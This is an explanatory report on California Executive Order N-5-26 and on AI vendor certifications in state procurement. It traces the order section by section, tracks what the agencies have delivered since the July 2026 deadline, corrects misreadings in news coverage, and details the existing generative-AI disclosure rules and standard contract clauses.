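# AI Vendor Certification for California State Contracts under Executive Order N-5-26

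## What the order asks for and who must act

California Governor Gavin Newsom issued Executive Order N-5-26 on 30 March 2026 to direct how his administration buys and uses artificial intelligence. In its first section, he told two departments to recommend new certifications in which companies that sell to the state would attest to, and explain, their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. A certification here is a signed statement that a state agency can require as part of a bid or contract. To attest is to state formally that the company has certain policies or safeguards, without outside proof unless the buyer requires it.

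N-5-26 follows Executive Order N-12-23, which Newsom signed in September 2023 and the State of California publishes as *Executive order* on its generative AI (GenAI) website. In the earlier order, he told state agencies to write guidelines for buying generative AI, meaning AI systems that produce text, images, audio, video or code, and then to update the state's contract terms to match. As a result, bidders have had to tell the state since 2024 when they offer or use generative AI. A certification under N-5-26 would also cover what they do to prevent its misuse.

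In the recitals (the opening "whereas" paragraphs) of *Executive Order N-5-26*, from the California Governor's Office, Newsom justifies the order by calling public procurement "one of the most powerful tools available to governments to shape market behavior". The idea is that companies will build safeguards to win state contracts, and that their other customers will benefit too. The law firm Ropes & Gray finds this plausible because larger companies may carry the requirements into their own contracting and smaller ones may adopt them as a credential. The recitals include no figure for California's spending on AI, so it is hard to judge how much influence the state has as a buyer. The press release, *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026), also from the Governor's Office, is more openly political and contrasts California's approach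 with the federal government's "recent contracting missteps".

### How California buys technology

A department that wants to buy software first works out what it needs and gets internal approvals. It then issues a solicitation, a public request for bids or proposals. Companies submit bids, the department evaluates them and awards a contract, and a contract manager oversees the work. The State of California's *Procurement process for GenAI* follows the same sequence, with extra checks for products that include generative AI. The state normally buys information technology through competition. *Public Contract Code section 12102*, in Public.Law's edition, lets the director of the Department of General Services waive competition when only one product can meet the state's need or when an emergency leaves no time for it.

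The California Department of General Services' *Chapter 2300*, the generative AI chapter of the state's purchasing manual, counts any response, offer, quote or proposal as a bid, and includes simple purchase orders as contracts. The chapter applies whatever the dollar amount, with some exceptions, so a small firm selling a modest subscription is a bidder too.

Three bodies matter for the order:

- The Department of General Services (DGS) sets the state's purchasing rules and standard contract terms. It also delegates purchasing authority to departments that show they can buy within the rules, as the California Department of Technology's *IT Executive Resource Guide* (2026) explains.
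- The California Department of Technology (CDT) sets state technology policy and oversees the buying for technology projects that it has not delegated.
- The Government Operations Agency (GovOps) is a cabinet-level agency that reports to the Governor. Its own list, the California Government Operations Agency's *Our Departments, Boards and Programs*, includes both DGS and CDT.

Newsom named both DGS and CDT in section 1 because the law divides authority over the subject between them. Under *Public Contract Code section 12100* (also on Public.Law), CDT has final authority over information technology procurement policy. DGS has final authority over most procurement procedures; the main exceptions are telecommunications and technology projects that CDT supervises. A new certification raises questions of both policy (whether the state should want such statements from vendors) and procedure (which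 form vendors use and at what stage of a bid).

Neither department can ignore the Governor's order. The director of the California Department of Technology (CDT) serves at the Governor's pleasure, under a provision in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), and CDT's *Executive Orders Related to IT* describes executive orders as "policy directives to state agencies". Such an order directs only the Governor's administration, so a company outside it has nothing to comply with until a department turns the directive into a rule or a contract term.

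### The order, section by section

Under Section 1, DGS and CDT must send the Governor recommendations for certifications that "may be incorporated" into state contracting. The order does not require the state to incorporate them, and allows it to do so only "where consistent with existing procurement statutes and regulations". If a proposed certification conflicted with a purchasing statute, the departments could not adopt it under this order unless the Legislature first changed the statute.

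The order describes certifications "allowing" companies to attest to and explain their policies and safeguards. This could mean a requirement or a voluntary statement that earns a bidder some credit in the evaluation, and Newsom left the choice to the recommendations. Most commentators read it as a future requirement, and Ropes & Gray write that companies "would be required" to attest. That is a reasonable forecast, since a certification that nobody has to sign would do little.

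Three kinds of misuse follow, introduced by "including but not limited to", so that DGS and CDT may add others:

- **Illegal content.** The order speaks of its "exploitation or distribution" and gives two examples. One is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which includes material generated by AI. The other is non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent.
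- **Harmful bias.** The concern is the use of models whose output is harmfully biased, or which "lack governance to reduce the risk" of it. A vendor could thus fall short without any biased output to its name, merely because nobody in the company has the job of looking for it.
- **Civil rights and civil liberties.** The examples are free speech, voting, human autonomy, and protections against unlawful discrimination, detention and surveillance.

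The order does not define "harmful bias" or "human autonomy", or set a standard for how much safeguarding is enough. It is also unclear which products section 1 covers. The order refers to "entities seeking to do business with the state" and "their technologies" without limiting either to generative AI, and Ropes & Gray lists whether it reaches beyond generative AI among the points the recommendations would have to settle. The words "as applicable" suggest that a vendor would answer only for risks its product carries, so a company that sells transcription software, for example, would have little to explain about generated images.

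Under section 2, CDT's chief information security officer reviews new federal designations of companies as supply chain risks. If the officer finds a designation improper, DGS and CDT help departments keep buying from that company. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) pointed out that this is the only section without a deadline. In section 3, Newsom asks GovOps to recommend changes to the contractor responsibility rules, which legally determine whether a company is fit to receive a public contract. The changes are meant to help the state avoid companies that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties.

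Section 4 covers the state's own use of AI. GovOps and its departments are to give employees access to vetted generative AI tools, share good purchasing practices, update the State Digital Strategy, expand training, and pilot a website or application that arranges public services by life event, such as finding a job or recovering from a disaster. They must also publish a toolkit on data minimization, the practice of collecting no more personal data than a task needs. The toolkit matters to vendors because it is to include special contract provisions. Section 5 directs CDT to issue guidance on how departments should watermark images and video that AI has generated or significantly altered.

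A standard closing clause states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court against the state, so a company or advocacy group could not sue on the order alone to make DGS and CDT deliver their recommendations.

### From recommendation to contract term

Newsom allowed 120 days from 30 March, so the deadline is Tuesday, 28 July 2026. Sections 1, 3, 4 and 5 share that deadline. For the certifications, only the first of five steps is due by then.

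1. **Recommendation.** DGS and CDT submit their proposals to the Governor. Section 1 contains no instruction to publish them, whereas Newsom told agencies to "publish" the data toolkit and to "issue" the watermarking guidance. That may be why no text of the recommendations has surfaced.
2. **The Governor's decision.** Newsom decides whether to adopt the proposals, and in what form. He set himself no deadline.
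3. **A DGS rule or form.** DGS, with CDT on matters of policy, writes the certification into the purchasing rules, the standard contract terms or a form for bidders.
4. **Solicitation.** Departments include the requirement in their requests for bids. From this point a company that wants the work has to respond to it.
5. **Signed contract.** The winning vendor accepts the terms. A contract creates a legal duty that a court can enforce, as the California Department of General Services' *State Contracting Manual* (2024) puts it in defining the word.

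Outsiders can best track the third step, because the law makes it public. *Public Contract Code section 12104*, on Public.Law, requires the State Contracting Manual to set out all the procedures the state uses in seeking bids for information technology. It also requires the state to announce every revision publicly, including on the DGS homepage. A vendor can therefore check the manual to see whether a certification is in force for technology bids. If the manual contains no such requirement, a law firm's forecast of one has not yet come true. Once a requirement is in the standard terms, a vendor has little room to bargain over it, because the State of California's *GenAI disclosure and contract language* forbids changes to those terms without the state's prior approval.

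N-12-23 shows how the later steps can go. Newsom signed it on 6 September 2023 and asked for purchasing guidelines by January 2024. The California Department of General Services (DGS) announced the first rules on 21 March 2024 in a bulletin, *Initial Procurement Guidance Applicable to ALL Purchases (IT & Non-IT)*. The rules required bidders to complete a disclosure form and applied only to new solicitations. Before making the terms permanent, DGS showed vendors a draft at a virtual forum and took written comments, according to the trade publication Industry Insider. On 20 February 2025, a second DGS bulletin, *Updated Procurement Guidance Applicable to ALL Purchases (IT & Non-IT)*, added generative AI clauses to the state's model contracts and retired the disclosure form.

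The first duty on bidders came about six and a half months after the 2023 order, and the permanent contract language took more than seventeen months. N-5-26 could well take longer, because it asks the departments only for recommendations, and Newsom must decide what to do with them before there is any rule. The 2023 order had already told agencies to issue guidelines and update contract terms.

### Where summaries depart from the text

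Much of the coverage skipped those steps. Reuters's *California AI order requires firms seeking state contracts to have safeguards* (Méndez, 2026) reported that the order "requires firms seeking contracts with the state to provide safeguards". StateScoop's *California tightens AI vendor oversight through executive order* likewise reported that it requires companies to demonstrate how they reduce risks. A Bloomberg Government commentary, *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up*, gave agencies 120 days to "roll out" certification requirements, when the 120 days are for proposing them. The headline of law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* (2026) describes the order as "imposing" new requirements on state contractors, although the article correctly describes certifications that "may be incorporated". Industry Insider's *Newsom Issues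 New Executive Order on Generative AI* correctly reported that the departments must recommend changes.

Under section 1, companies would give their own account of their policies and safeguards, a model Ropes & Gray call self-certification. The order does not require an audit. It also does not require vendors to back their statements with documents or an outside review, though nothing in section 1 forbids DGS and CDT from recommending this.

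The order does not reopen existing state contracts. The law firm Akin Gump, in *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), describes it as forward-looking, with no direction to agencies to re-evaluate those contracts. But under *Chapter 2300*, older technology contracts that use the state's general provisions must add the 2025 generative AI definitions and disclosure duties when the parties amend them. If DGS treated certification the same way, it would apply to existing vendors at their next contract amendment.

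Some summaries also misstated what content the order covers. The American Bazaar reported that companies will have to show policies against "violent pornography", a phrase that doesn't appear in the order. The order covers illegal content and names two examples, CSAM and non-consensual intimate imagery. The difference matters to anyone drafting an attestation because much violent material is lawful, and an intimate image can be unlawful without showing violence.

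The Governor's press release paraphrases the order loosely in two places. It describes the second area as models that display bias "or lack technology to prevent such bias", while the order refers to "governance" and aims only to reduce the risk. A vendor working from the press release might describe a software filter and omit the people and procedures that the order's wording points to. The release also credits GovOps with developing the contracting plan, but section 1 gives that job to DGS and CDT. This error is small, since GovOps oversees both departments.

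N-5-26 could also be confused with *Executive Order N-9-26* (California Governor's Office, 2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September 2026. The later order deals with the safety of the most capable AI models and with independent verification organizations, outside bodies that California will certify to review AI systems for safety risks. Under N-5-26, by contrast, the seller would certify something about itself. Newsom refers to N-5-26 in one recital of the September order but mentions no vendor certification adopted under it.

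## What the agencies have delivered since the deadline

By early December 2026, more than four months after the 28 July deadline, neither the text of the certification recommendations nor a purchasing rule based on them had appeared. DGS and CDT may well have sent the Governor their proposals on time without releasing them, since the order did not require them to publish anything. Of the order's other products, a toolkit on data minimization is online, but the rest are harder to trace.

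The last official account of the certification work predates the deadline. On 14 May, DGS procurement staff told a meeting of state buyers that they were developing "policy updates to promote responsible AI usage" with CDT, and that recommendations were due to the Governor by the end of July. The California Department of General Services' *Meeting Recap* (2026) contains no draft certification and does not indicate whether signing one would be mandatory.

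The meeting is part of a quarterly series for state purchasing officials, listed in the California Department of General Services' *Purchasing Authority Round Table*. The group met every February, May, August and November in 2024 and 2025. Recaps from August and November 2026 would be the first to cover the period after the deadline, but the latest recap found is from May.

### Where a binding rule would appear

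The California Department of General Services (DGS) announces changes to its purchasing rules in numbered notices to state buyers. Its index, *Broadcast Bulletins*, sorts them into policy, contract, event and FI$Cal bulletins (FI$Cal is the state's financial management system). New rules normally come in policy bulletins, whose numbers begin with P.

The California Department of General Services' February 2025 bulletin on generative AI purchasing, P-03-25, named the parts of the 2023 order it was carrying out, items 3a and 3c, and gave an effective date of 20 February 2025. A bulletin that made an AI vendor certification binding would very likely do the same, citing section 1 of N-5-26 and giving an effective date. Anyone who says the certification is in force should be able to supply the bulletin's number.

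DGS issued at least four policy bulletins between July and September 2026:

- P-02-26, of 9 July, is the California Department of General Services' *Launch of Pulse digital magazine* (2026).
- P-03-26, of 6 August, is *eMarketplace Go-Live and Required FI$Cal User Requisition Processor Role* (2026). It requires state buyers to use a new online marketplace from 31 August.
- P-04-26, *eMarketplace Go Live and Training Courses Available* (2026), offers courses on that marketplace.
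- P-06-26, of 8 September, is the *Contract Classification Quick Guide* (2026). It gathers existing policy on how to classify a contract and tells buyers to "continue to adhere to existing policy".

None of these deals with certifications for AI vendors. But P-05-26 is missing from the sequence, and DGS may have issued others since September, so confirming that nothing has changed would require checking P-05-26 and anything numbered P-07-26 or higher. The index alone is not enough, because it can lag behind the bulletins.

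The other types of bulletin are also worth checking. In 2024 and 2025, DGS issued six bulletins whose titles refer to generative AI requirements or contract terms. Four were policy bulletins, one was a contract bulletin that applied the requirements to purchases under statewide agreements, and one was an event bulletin on generative AI contract language. GovTech's *DGS Alerts Tech Vendors to New GenAI Rules in State Contracts* reports that DGS also used a bulletin to invite vendors to the forum on its draft terms. If DGS consults vendors on a certification in the same way, an invitation could be the first public sign of it.

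An executive order can become a purchasing rule faster than the 2023 order did. Newsom signed N-30-25, on government efficiency, on 15 July 2025. The California Department of General Services (DGS) raised departments' purchasing limits in response on 7 November, less than four months later, according to its new magazine, *Pulse* (2026). That change gave departments more freedom and imposed no requirements on vendors, so it's an imperfect guide to how long a certification would take. Departments then had until 31 March 2026 to update their purchasing manuals, so a new rule can take months to reach every department's procedures after DGS announces it.

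At the May meeting, DGS promised policy updates and revised bidder instructions, "including certification/T&C guidance", later in the year. The recap lists these under general updates to the State Contracting Manual, separately from N-5-26, though the two projects are easy to confuse. Before Newsom issued the order, DGS was already working to consolidate the certifications that bidders sign. The California Department of General Services' *Meeting Recap* (2026) from February gives the example of paperwork under the Darfur Contracting Act, which concerns companies that do business in Sudan.

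DGS was considering whether to consolidate these documents by writing them into the General Provisions, the state's standard contract terms, or by putting them in a single document for vendors to sign. In February it expected to finish by the end of 2026, and in May it called the project nearly complete. A new bidder form with "certification" in its title may therefore have nothing to do with AI. The consolidation could still matter for N-5-26, since DGS would have an obvious place to put an AI certification if the Governor approved one.

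In August 2025, DGS began letting agencies buy off-the-shelf cloud software with a purchase order, because it was hard to get vendors to sign a contract containing the state's provisions. If DGS put an AI certification only in those provisions, some cloud software sellers might never sign it. A separate form would avoid that problem but add to the paperwork that DGS has been trying to reduce.

The California Department of Technology (CDT) issues Technology Letters and numbered policy announcements. It also publishes summaries of changes to the State Administrative Manual and the Statewide Information Management Manual, which hold the state's technology policies and forms. Around the deadline, the newest items on its website were Technology Letter 26-01, announcement PS-033 and manual revisions from February 2026. None of the titles mentioned vendor certification or watermarking. This suggests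 that CDT had not announced anything on either subject up to July, but it may have done so later.

The California Department of Technology's list of executive orders is a poor guide to what is in force. It describes N-5-26 as requiring the department and the Department of General Services to "develop new AI procurement standards, vendor certifications, and safeguards", but the order calls only for recommendations on certifications. The list also dates the order 20 March instead of 30 March, and it links to no standard or certification form. A reader who relied on this description could wrongly assume that the standards had to exist by the end of July.

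For a particular bid, the solicitation matters most. A vendor should read its instructions, required forms and attached contract terms, and note the revision date of any standard terms. If the solicitation requires an AI safeguards certification, the vendor has to respond to that requirement even if it has found no bulletin on the subject. It can also ask the contracting department which rule the requirement comes from, because the department might have written the requirement itself.

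### The deliverables one by one

Some tasks in the order would not produce a public document, so a deliverable marked "unconfirmed" in the table may well exist. The two sets of recommendations go only to the Governor, and several other tasks are activities, such as expanding training.

| Deliverable | Responsible | What the order asks | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor certification recommendations | DGS and CDT | Submit to the Governor | In development in May; no public text has surfaced |
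| Contractor responsibility recommendations | GovOps, consulting DGS and CDT | Submit to the Governor | Unconfirmed |
| Watermarking guidance | CDT, with GovOps | Issue to departments | Not among CDT's listed policies around the deadline; unconfirmed since |
| Data minimization toolkit | GovOps and its departments | Publish | A toolkit is online, without a date |
| State Digital Strategy update | GovOps and its departments | Update | Unconfirmed |
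| Life-event service pilot | GovOps and its departments | Develop | Unconfirmed |
| Training on emerging technology | GovOps and its departments | Expand | CDT lists AI courses; expansion unconfirmed |
| Employee access to AI tools | GovOps and its departments | Facilitate | A contract process exists under an earlier order |
| Sharing of good practice | GovOps and its departments | Use two existing state groups | Unconfirmed |

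**Certification recommendations.** The best evidence from after the deadline is indirect. Newsom's September order, N-9-26, mentions no certification resulting from N-5-26, although its recitals list results of the 2023 order, including purchasing guidelines, training and pilot projects. Those recitals would have been a natural place to mention a certification already in force. The omission is only weak evidence that none was, because the September order is about a different subject. It also doesn't show whether DGS and CDT had submitted their recommendations.

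Someone who needs a firmer answer could file a public records request with either department, asking for both the text and the date of submission. The state might resist releasing advice to the Governor, but the date alone would show whether the departments had finished the first step.

**Contractor responsibility.** The California Governor's Office asked GovOps for changes to the rules on which companies are fit for public contracts, including the powers to suspend a company and to declare it ineligible. Any change that needed a new law would appear as a bill, and a change to state regulations would also leave a public record. For example, when DGS proposed new regulations for its small business program, it announced a public comment period in a bulletin, and in May 2026 the proposal was awaiting review by the Office of Administrative Law. A company worried about suspension should follow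 bills and proposed regulations as well as the purchasing manual.

CDT's watermarking guidance must follow industry practice and two sections of the California AI Transparency Act (Business and Professions Code sections 22757.2 and 22757.3). The guidance is for departments, but it would also matter to companies that sell them image or video tools, because a department that has to watermark its images will want a product that can do so.

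The law behind the guidance has since changed. On 30 September, Newsom signed measures that prohibit deleting a digital watermark, allow access to metadata that helps people tell whether AI made something, and strengthen the AI Transparency Act (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). CDT may need to revise any guidance it issued by the July deadline. A vendor should check the date on any version it is given and compare the guidance with the amended law.

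**Data minimization toolkit.** This is the deliverable with the most to show. CalData's *Data minimization and privacy toolkit* is on the website of the Office of Data and Innovation, one of the bodies that the order made responsible for the work. It offers five starting points, depending on what a department needs:

- learning the basics
- adopting best practices
- finding and removing data that the department does not need
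- responding to an outside request for data
- making sure that vendors meet the department's expectations on privacy

The last one is the most relevant to vendors. Its stated purpose is to "embed data minimization principles in contracts". A department that followed this advice might ask a supplier to collect less personal data or delete it sooner, and could do so without waiting for any AI certification.

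It's less clear that the toolkit fulfils the order. Newsom asked for best practices, templates, special contract provisions and program review checklists. The opening page covers best practices and points to help with contracts, but contains no clauses, templates or checklists. Vendors can check the contracts section for wording that a department could paste into an agreement, since general advice to collect less data would be useful but would not be a contract provision.

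The opening page has no publication date and does not mention N-5-26, so readers cannot tell from it whether the office wrote the toolkit in response to the order or met the deadline. CalData updates the toolkit when needs change, so anyone who relies on a clause from it should save a dated copy. The order also called for helping selected departments with sensitive data put the toolkit into practice, and the toolkit's publication online does not show that this help has begun.

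**Digital strategy and life-event pilot.** The revised State Digital Strategy is meant to identify ways generative AI can make government more transparent and accountable, improve its performance and make services easier to reach. The order asks only for a pilot of the life-event service, so even a successful pilot could be limited to a few services.

These two tasks have little direct effect on a vendor's attestation, but they could lead to contracts. If the state hires a company to build the life-event service, the solicitation would be worth checking for new language about safeguards.

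CDT's website lists generative AI training and a "Gen AI Bootcamp" for state staff. The order asked agencies to expand training through partnerships with industry and nonprofit groups, but the course titles don't show whether they have done so. DGS is also rebuilding its training program for procurement staff. It announced the change in February, before Newsom signed N-5-26, and planned to start pilot testing in May. Those courses could matter if the state adopts a certification, because buyers will have to judge vendors' written explanations.

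**Employee access and shared practice.** The California Department of Technology (CDT) has set up a contract process for generative AI office tools, described in its *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contract Process for GenAI*. The process serves the same goal as N-5-26, but CDT set it up under the 2025 efficiency order, N-30-25, so it is not a result of N-5-26.

N-5-26 also told agencies to use the State Technology Council and the AI Community of Practice to share what they have learned about buying and using AI responsibly. In an informal exchange at a different forum, the May purchasing meeting, the transportation department, Caltrans, asked whether other agencies had used generative AI successfully, because it was exploring tools for handling customer requests. Others named the products they used, but the recap records no discussion of safeguards or vendor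 policies.

### A surge in AI solicitations

NationGraph (2026), which tracks government solicitations, instead treats the certification standards as already set and attributes a rise in AI purchasing to them. It counted nine AI-related solicitations in California in the 30 days ending 27 August 2026, compared with an average of 2.8 a month over the previous year. It says the rise began in the last week of July, just as the deadline passed, and that agencies that had been waiting for the new rules "now had what they needed to move".

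NationGraph's count of nine solicitations may be right, but its explanation is doubtful. The article misstates the order by describing it as directing CDT and DGS to publish certification requirements, and it cites no bulletin, manual section or form containing them. NationGraph writes that the new approach is "showing up in solicitation documents" but quotes no certification clause from any of the nine, though even one would have been far better evidence than the number of solicitations.

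The buyers are also a problem, because the four that NationGraph names are all local bodies. They are the Alameda City Housing Authority, the Los Angeles Department of Building and Safety, the Sanitation Districts of Los Angeles County and the San Diego Police Department. N-5-26 directs the Governor's administration, so none of them had to wait for its recommendations before buying AI. They might choose to copy a state standard, but the article offers no evidence that they did. It also mentions an irrigation district in Grass Valley that was drafting an AI policy, and presents this as a sign of the order's influence. But the reasons it reports from the district's minutes are cybersecurity, data privacy and ethical risks, which any public body might have without the order.

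Nine is not a remarkable number by NationGraph's own figures, either. It counted 17 solicitations in July 2025, eight months before Newsom signed the order, and attributed that peak mainly to schools and colleges and to a large project at CalSTRS, the teachers' pension fund. An average of 2.8 a month is about 34 a year, so July 2025 alone had half a typical year's total. A twelve-month average ending in the summer of 2026 leaves that month out, which makes the recent rise look more unusual than it was. With numbers this small, a few unrelated projects can triple the monthly count.

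New departmental budgets may explain the timing more simply, since California's fiscal year begins on 1 July and both increases came soon afterwards. Two summers are too few to establish a seasonal pattern. But solicitations take time to prepare, and those issued in the last week of July were probably well under way before anyone could have read a new state standard.

The order does not mention a registry of certified vendors or exclude vendors for failing to certify, although NationGraph expects CDT to publish a registry and warns that vendors who cannot meet CDT's requirements will be ineligible for California contracts. Vendors therefore do not need to look for a place to register. They can ask the department running their next bid whether the solicitation includes an AI certification and, if so, which rule requires it.

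## Disclosing generative AI in a bid and accepting the state's terms

Every written state solicitation already includes a paragraph on generative AI. Bidders must disclose certain uses of the technology in writing, and the winning bidder accepts contract clauses on bias, errors and the state's data. A certification under N-5-26 would add to these duties.

### When a bidder has to disclose

Departments must use the same disclosure wording in every solicitation and may not change it. The wording is in the California Department of General Services' *Solicitations* (2025), part of Chapter 23 of the purchasing manual, and covers two situations:

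- The bidder intends to provide generative AI as a deliverable, meaning something the state receives under the contract.
- The bidder intends to use generative AI, including a third party's, to complete all or part of a deliverable that "materially impacts" the functionality of a state system, risk to the state or performance of the contract.

Disclosure depends on importance only in the second situation. A company selling the state a chatbot has to disclose it even if few people will use it, while a company that uses one to edit its own marketing probably has nothing to report.

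The California State Administrative Manual's *Artificial Intelligence Introduction* defines a material impact as a significant, substantial effect, financial or operational, that would reasonably influence a decision. It gives examples of each kind:

- **A state system:** using generative AI to write source code or perform acceptance testing.
- **Risk to the state:** using it to examine non-public data, or to help make decisions that affect public health, safety or welfare.
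- **Contract performance:** using it to draft reports or other deliverables without human review.

The example of non-public data probably affects the most vendors, because the term includes personal information, which much government work involves. Human review does not always remove the duty to disclose. A consultant who carefully edits an AI-drafted report still has to disclose the AI if it processed confidential case files.

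The examples are broader than the definitions beside them. For a state system, the definition covers only work that could cause major disruption to state operations if done poorly. A programmer who uses a coding assistant on a minor web page therefore fits the example but perhaps not the definition. Disclosing is safer in doubtful cases. The department will then assess the risk, may add contract terms, and at worst may reject the bid as too risky. A company that fails to disclose can lose the contract after it has started work.

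State law defines generative AI as AI that can produce synthetic content resembling its training data, so software that only ranks applicants or matches faces probably does not qualify. Its seller would then have no generative AI to disclose, even if the software greatly affects people's lives.

### From a compulsory form to a written notice

The California Department of General Services (DGS) set the disclosure rules in three main bulletins. The first was P-03-24, *Initial Procurement Guidance Applicable to ALL Purchases (IT & Non-IT)* (2024). From 21 March 2024, bidders had to return a form called the STD 1000 with their bids, and departments had until 30 April to put the rules fully into effect.

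P-05-24, the California Department of General Services' *Updated Procurement Guidance Applicable to ALL Purchases (IT & Non-IT)* (2024), followed on 1 July with stricter rules. Each bidder had to state on the form whether it would use or offer generative AI, and a company that did not return the form faced disqualification. Buyers could still allow bidders a reasonable time to supply a missing form or signature. The bulletin exempted simple goods such as staplers and office furniture, but not a refrigerator that contained software. It also added contract language requiring contractors to report any previously unreported generative AI, however minor.

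The California Department of General Services retired the STD 1000 form less than a year after introducing it. The change came in its *Updated Procurement Guidance Applicable to ALL Purchases (IT & Non-IT)* (P-03-25, 2025), which also deleted the list of exempt purchases and updated the solicitation wording to include the material-impact test. The guidance took effect on 20 February 2025, and departments had to implement it fully by 20 March. The California Department of Technology's *Technology Letter 25-01* (2025) confirms that the form is no longer required.

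*Updated Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Procurement Requirements* (2025), a set of slides by lawyers at the California Department of General Services, describes the change as shifting the duty of notification to the bidder or contractor. Under the old rules, every bidder answered a direct question about GenAI. Now each company decides whether it has anything to report, and it can say nothing if it doesn't.

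The State Administrative Manual still lists exemptions, but they only excuse departments from the risk assessment. A company selling online news subscriptions may find its product on the list and wrongly conclude that it doesn't have to disclose generative AI.

Chapter 23 does not appear to have changed in 2026. The section with the solicitation wording still had its February 2025 revision date in July, and the California Department of General Services' (DGS) *Evaluation of Bids/Offers, Contract Award, and GenAI Disclosure* listed no revisions in August. DGS had promised other updates to the manual by the end of the year, so a vendor should check the date on each section it relies on.

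### Questions on the STD 1000 and a later form

The current rules do not prescribe the contents of a written notice, so the retired form is still a useful checklist. The last version, the California Department of General Services' *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Reporting and Factsheet* (2024), had six items:

1. the name, version and owner of every model, including its number of parameters (a measure of size)
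2. the applications that use the model, and the product's owner
3. a description of the product
4. its intended uses
5. the subject area for which the model is designed
6. an explanation of how the system avoids adverse effects on decisions about access to housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice

The person who signed the contract also signed the form, confirming that the company had reported all its generative AI use under the contract and would submit an updated form if it found or added more.

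Departments can still write their own forms, since Chapter 23 encourages buyers to work out with their chief information officers how bidders should notify them. The California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation, which runs the state prisons, has done so with its *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Reporting and Factsheet* (2025). Bidders describe the work, the steps AI will support and the steps people will still perform. They also explain how the department will receive and use the system, what data it handles and whether users will get training. The form omits the questions about model names and adverse effects.

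The sample answers on the prison form show why the second omission matters. They describe a drug counselling provider whose software uses incarcerated patients' medical and personal histories to generate treatment recommendations. This use of AI is highly consequential, yet the provider could complete every field without explaining how it checks the recommendations for bias.

### Undisclosed AI and AI added after award

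The department may disqualify a bidder that should have disclosed generative AI and did not. Once a contract is signed, the state's standard terms apply. For most technology other than cloud services, those terms are the California Department of General Services' *Information Technology General Provisions Non-Cloud Goods & Services* (2025).

Under these terms, the state can order a contractor to stop providing AI it has not reported. The state may also treat a failure to disclose or to stop as a material breach and terminate the contract for default, but only if the failure materially affects the system, risk to the state or performance. That limit gives little protection to a company whose undisclosed AI has been reading personal information, because the state's definition lists examining non-public data as an example of material risk.

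A contractor must also notify the state immediately if it intends to provide or use generative AI that meets the disclosure test, so it should give notice before switching on such a feature. Software companies could easily miss this requirement because they often add AI features in routine updates.

The rules are less clear about replacing one model with another. The contract clause does not mention changes to AI that the state already knows about. But the California Department of General Services tells contract managers to watch for them, and the State of California's *Contract monitoring and evaluation of GenAI technology* says vendors' changes must go to the department's chief information officer for a risk assessment. A vendor would do well to report a new model even if the product looks the same to its users.

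If the state approves AI that the contractor had not disclosed, the parties amend the contract. The amendment may add stricter terms, and the contractor cannot charge the state extra for accepting them.

### Clauses in the standard IT contract

The generative AI clauses form section 22 of the general provisions for both cloud and non-cloud technology. The California Department of General Services' bulletin P-02-25, *Updated General Provisions to Incorporate GenAI Contract Terms* (2025), applies them to solicitations released and contracts signed from 20 February 2025. A department that had issued its solicitation earlier still had to include the clauses in the final contract.

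An amendment to an older IT contract has to add only the new rules' definitions and disclosure duties, so the contract can continue without the clauses on discrimination, liability for AI errors and training on state data.

The non-cloud version defines some terms more broadly than everyday usage. "GenAI Training Data" includes data that a company uses to tune, test or validate a model. A "Prompt" is any input to the AI, even one the system detects or creates automatically.

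**Responsible use.** The contractor must ensure that the AI treats people fairly, does not discriminate and is reasonably designed to prevent unlawful, dangerous, offensive or otherwise harmful results. The contractor must also have the necessary consents and licences. If the AI produces a hallucination, meaning false, misleading or nonsensical output with no basis in real data, the contractor is liable for any adverse impact on the AI's output or on a deliverable. The clause makes no exception for errors that come from another company's model.

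**Training on state data.** A contractor may not use non-public state data to train or improve generative AI unless the state authorizes it in writing. The authorization must specify which data the contractor may use and for what purpose.

The contractor keeps its rights in the training data it provides. The parties agree that output from a state-provided prompt is not a derivative work of that data. If a court disagrees, the contractor must grant the state a permanent, royalty-free license to use the output for government purposes.

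A vendor can't avoid these clauses by attaching its own licence agreement or acceptable use policy, because the general provisions override any attached terms that conflict with them, including terms the vendor has passed on from the developer of its model.

### Extra terms for riskier systems

If the department's risk assessment and a consultation with CDT indicate moderate or high risk, the contract must also include the California Department of Technology's *State Model Generative AI (GenAI) Special Provisions*. These deal with five subjects:

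- **Security records.** The contractor gives the state reasonable access to the AI's security logs, data on response delays and related security data, free of charge.
- **Training data.** The state may add its own data, including non-public data, to the contractor's training data, and keeps ownership of what it adds.
- **Prompts.** State-provided prompts and the output from them count as state data. The contractor keeps prompts that qualify as its pre-existing materials, and must protect those it develops under the contract from unauthorized use and disclosure.
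- **Quality reviews.** The contractor measures the accuracy, relevance and bias of both the training data and the output over time. It shares the measurements and the underlying material on request, and the state may carry out its own audit.
- **Labels.** AI output that materially affects a deliverable must contain a digital watermark or another digital identification.

The quality reviews could be very hard for a supplier that licenses someone else's model, since the developer holds most of the training data and may not want to share it. Before bidding, the supplier should ask what the developer will provide, or it may promise the state information it cannot get.

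### The November 2024 drafts and the vendor forum

The California Department of General Services (DGS) sent drafts of these terms to technology vendors with a notice dated 18 November 2024, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Contract Language*. It also invited them to a one-hour online forum with CDT on 16 December. Written comments were due by 19 December, three days after the forum.

The final clauses differ in several ways from the draft, the California Department of General Services' *Generative AI ITGP*:

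- **Timing.** The draft required contractors to report AI they provided or used, by completing an STD 1000. The final version removes the form but requires notice as soon as a contractor intends to use the AI.
- **Material impact.** The draft used the term without defining it. The final clause refers to the definition in the State Administrative Manual.
- **Consequences.** A failure to disclose could count as a breach in the draft. It can now be a material breach, as can a failure to stop using the AI, and the clause expressly mentions termination for default.
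- **Amendments.** DGS removed a right for the state to add the Special Provisions without the contractor's agreement. Since the state can still order a contractor to stop using unreported AI, a company that refuses the extra terms may have to remove the feature.

The earlier version of the California Department of General Services' *State Model Generative AI Special Provisions* let contractors keep ownership of any prompt they provided, although the state received rights to prompts that were part of the work product. The final version protects only prompts that were pre-existing materials. The duties to measure bias and label output stayed almost the same.

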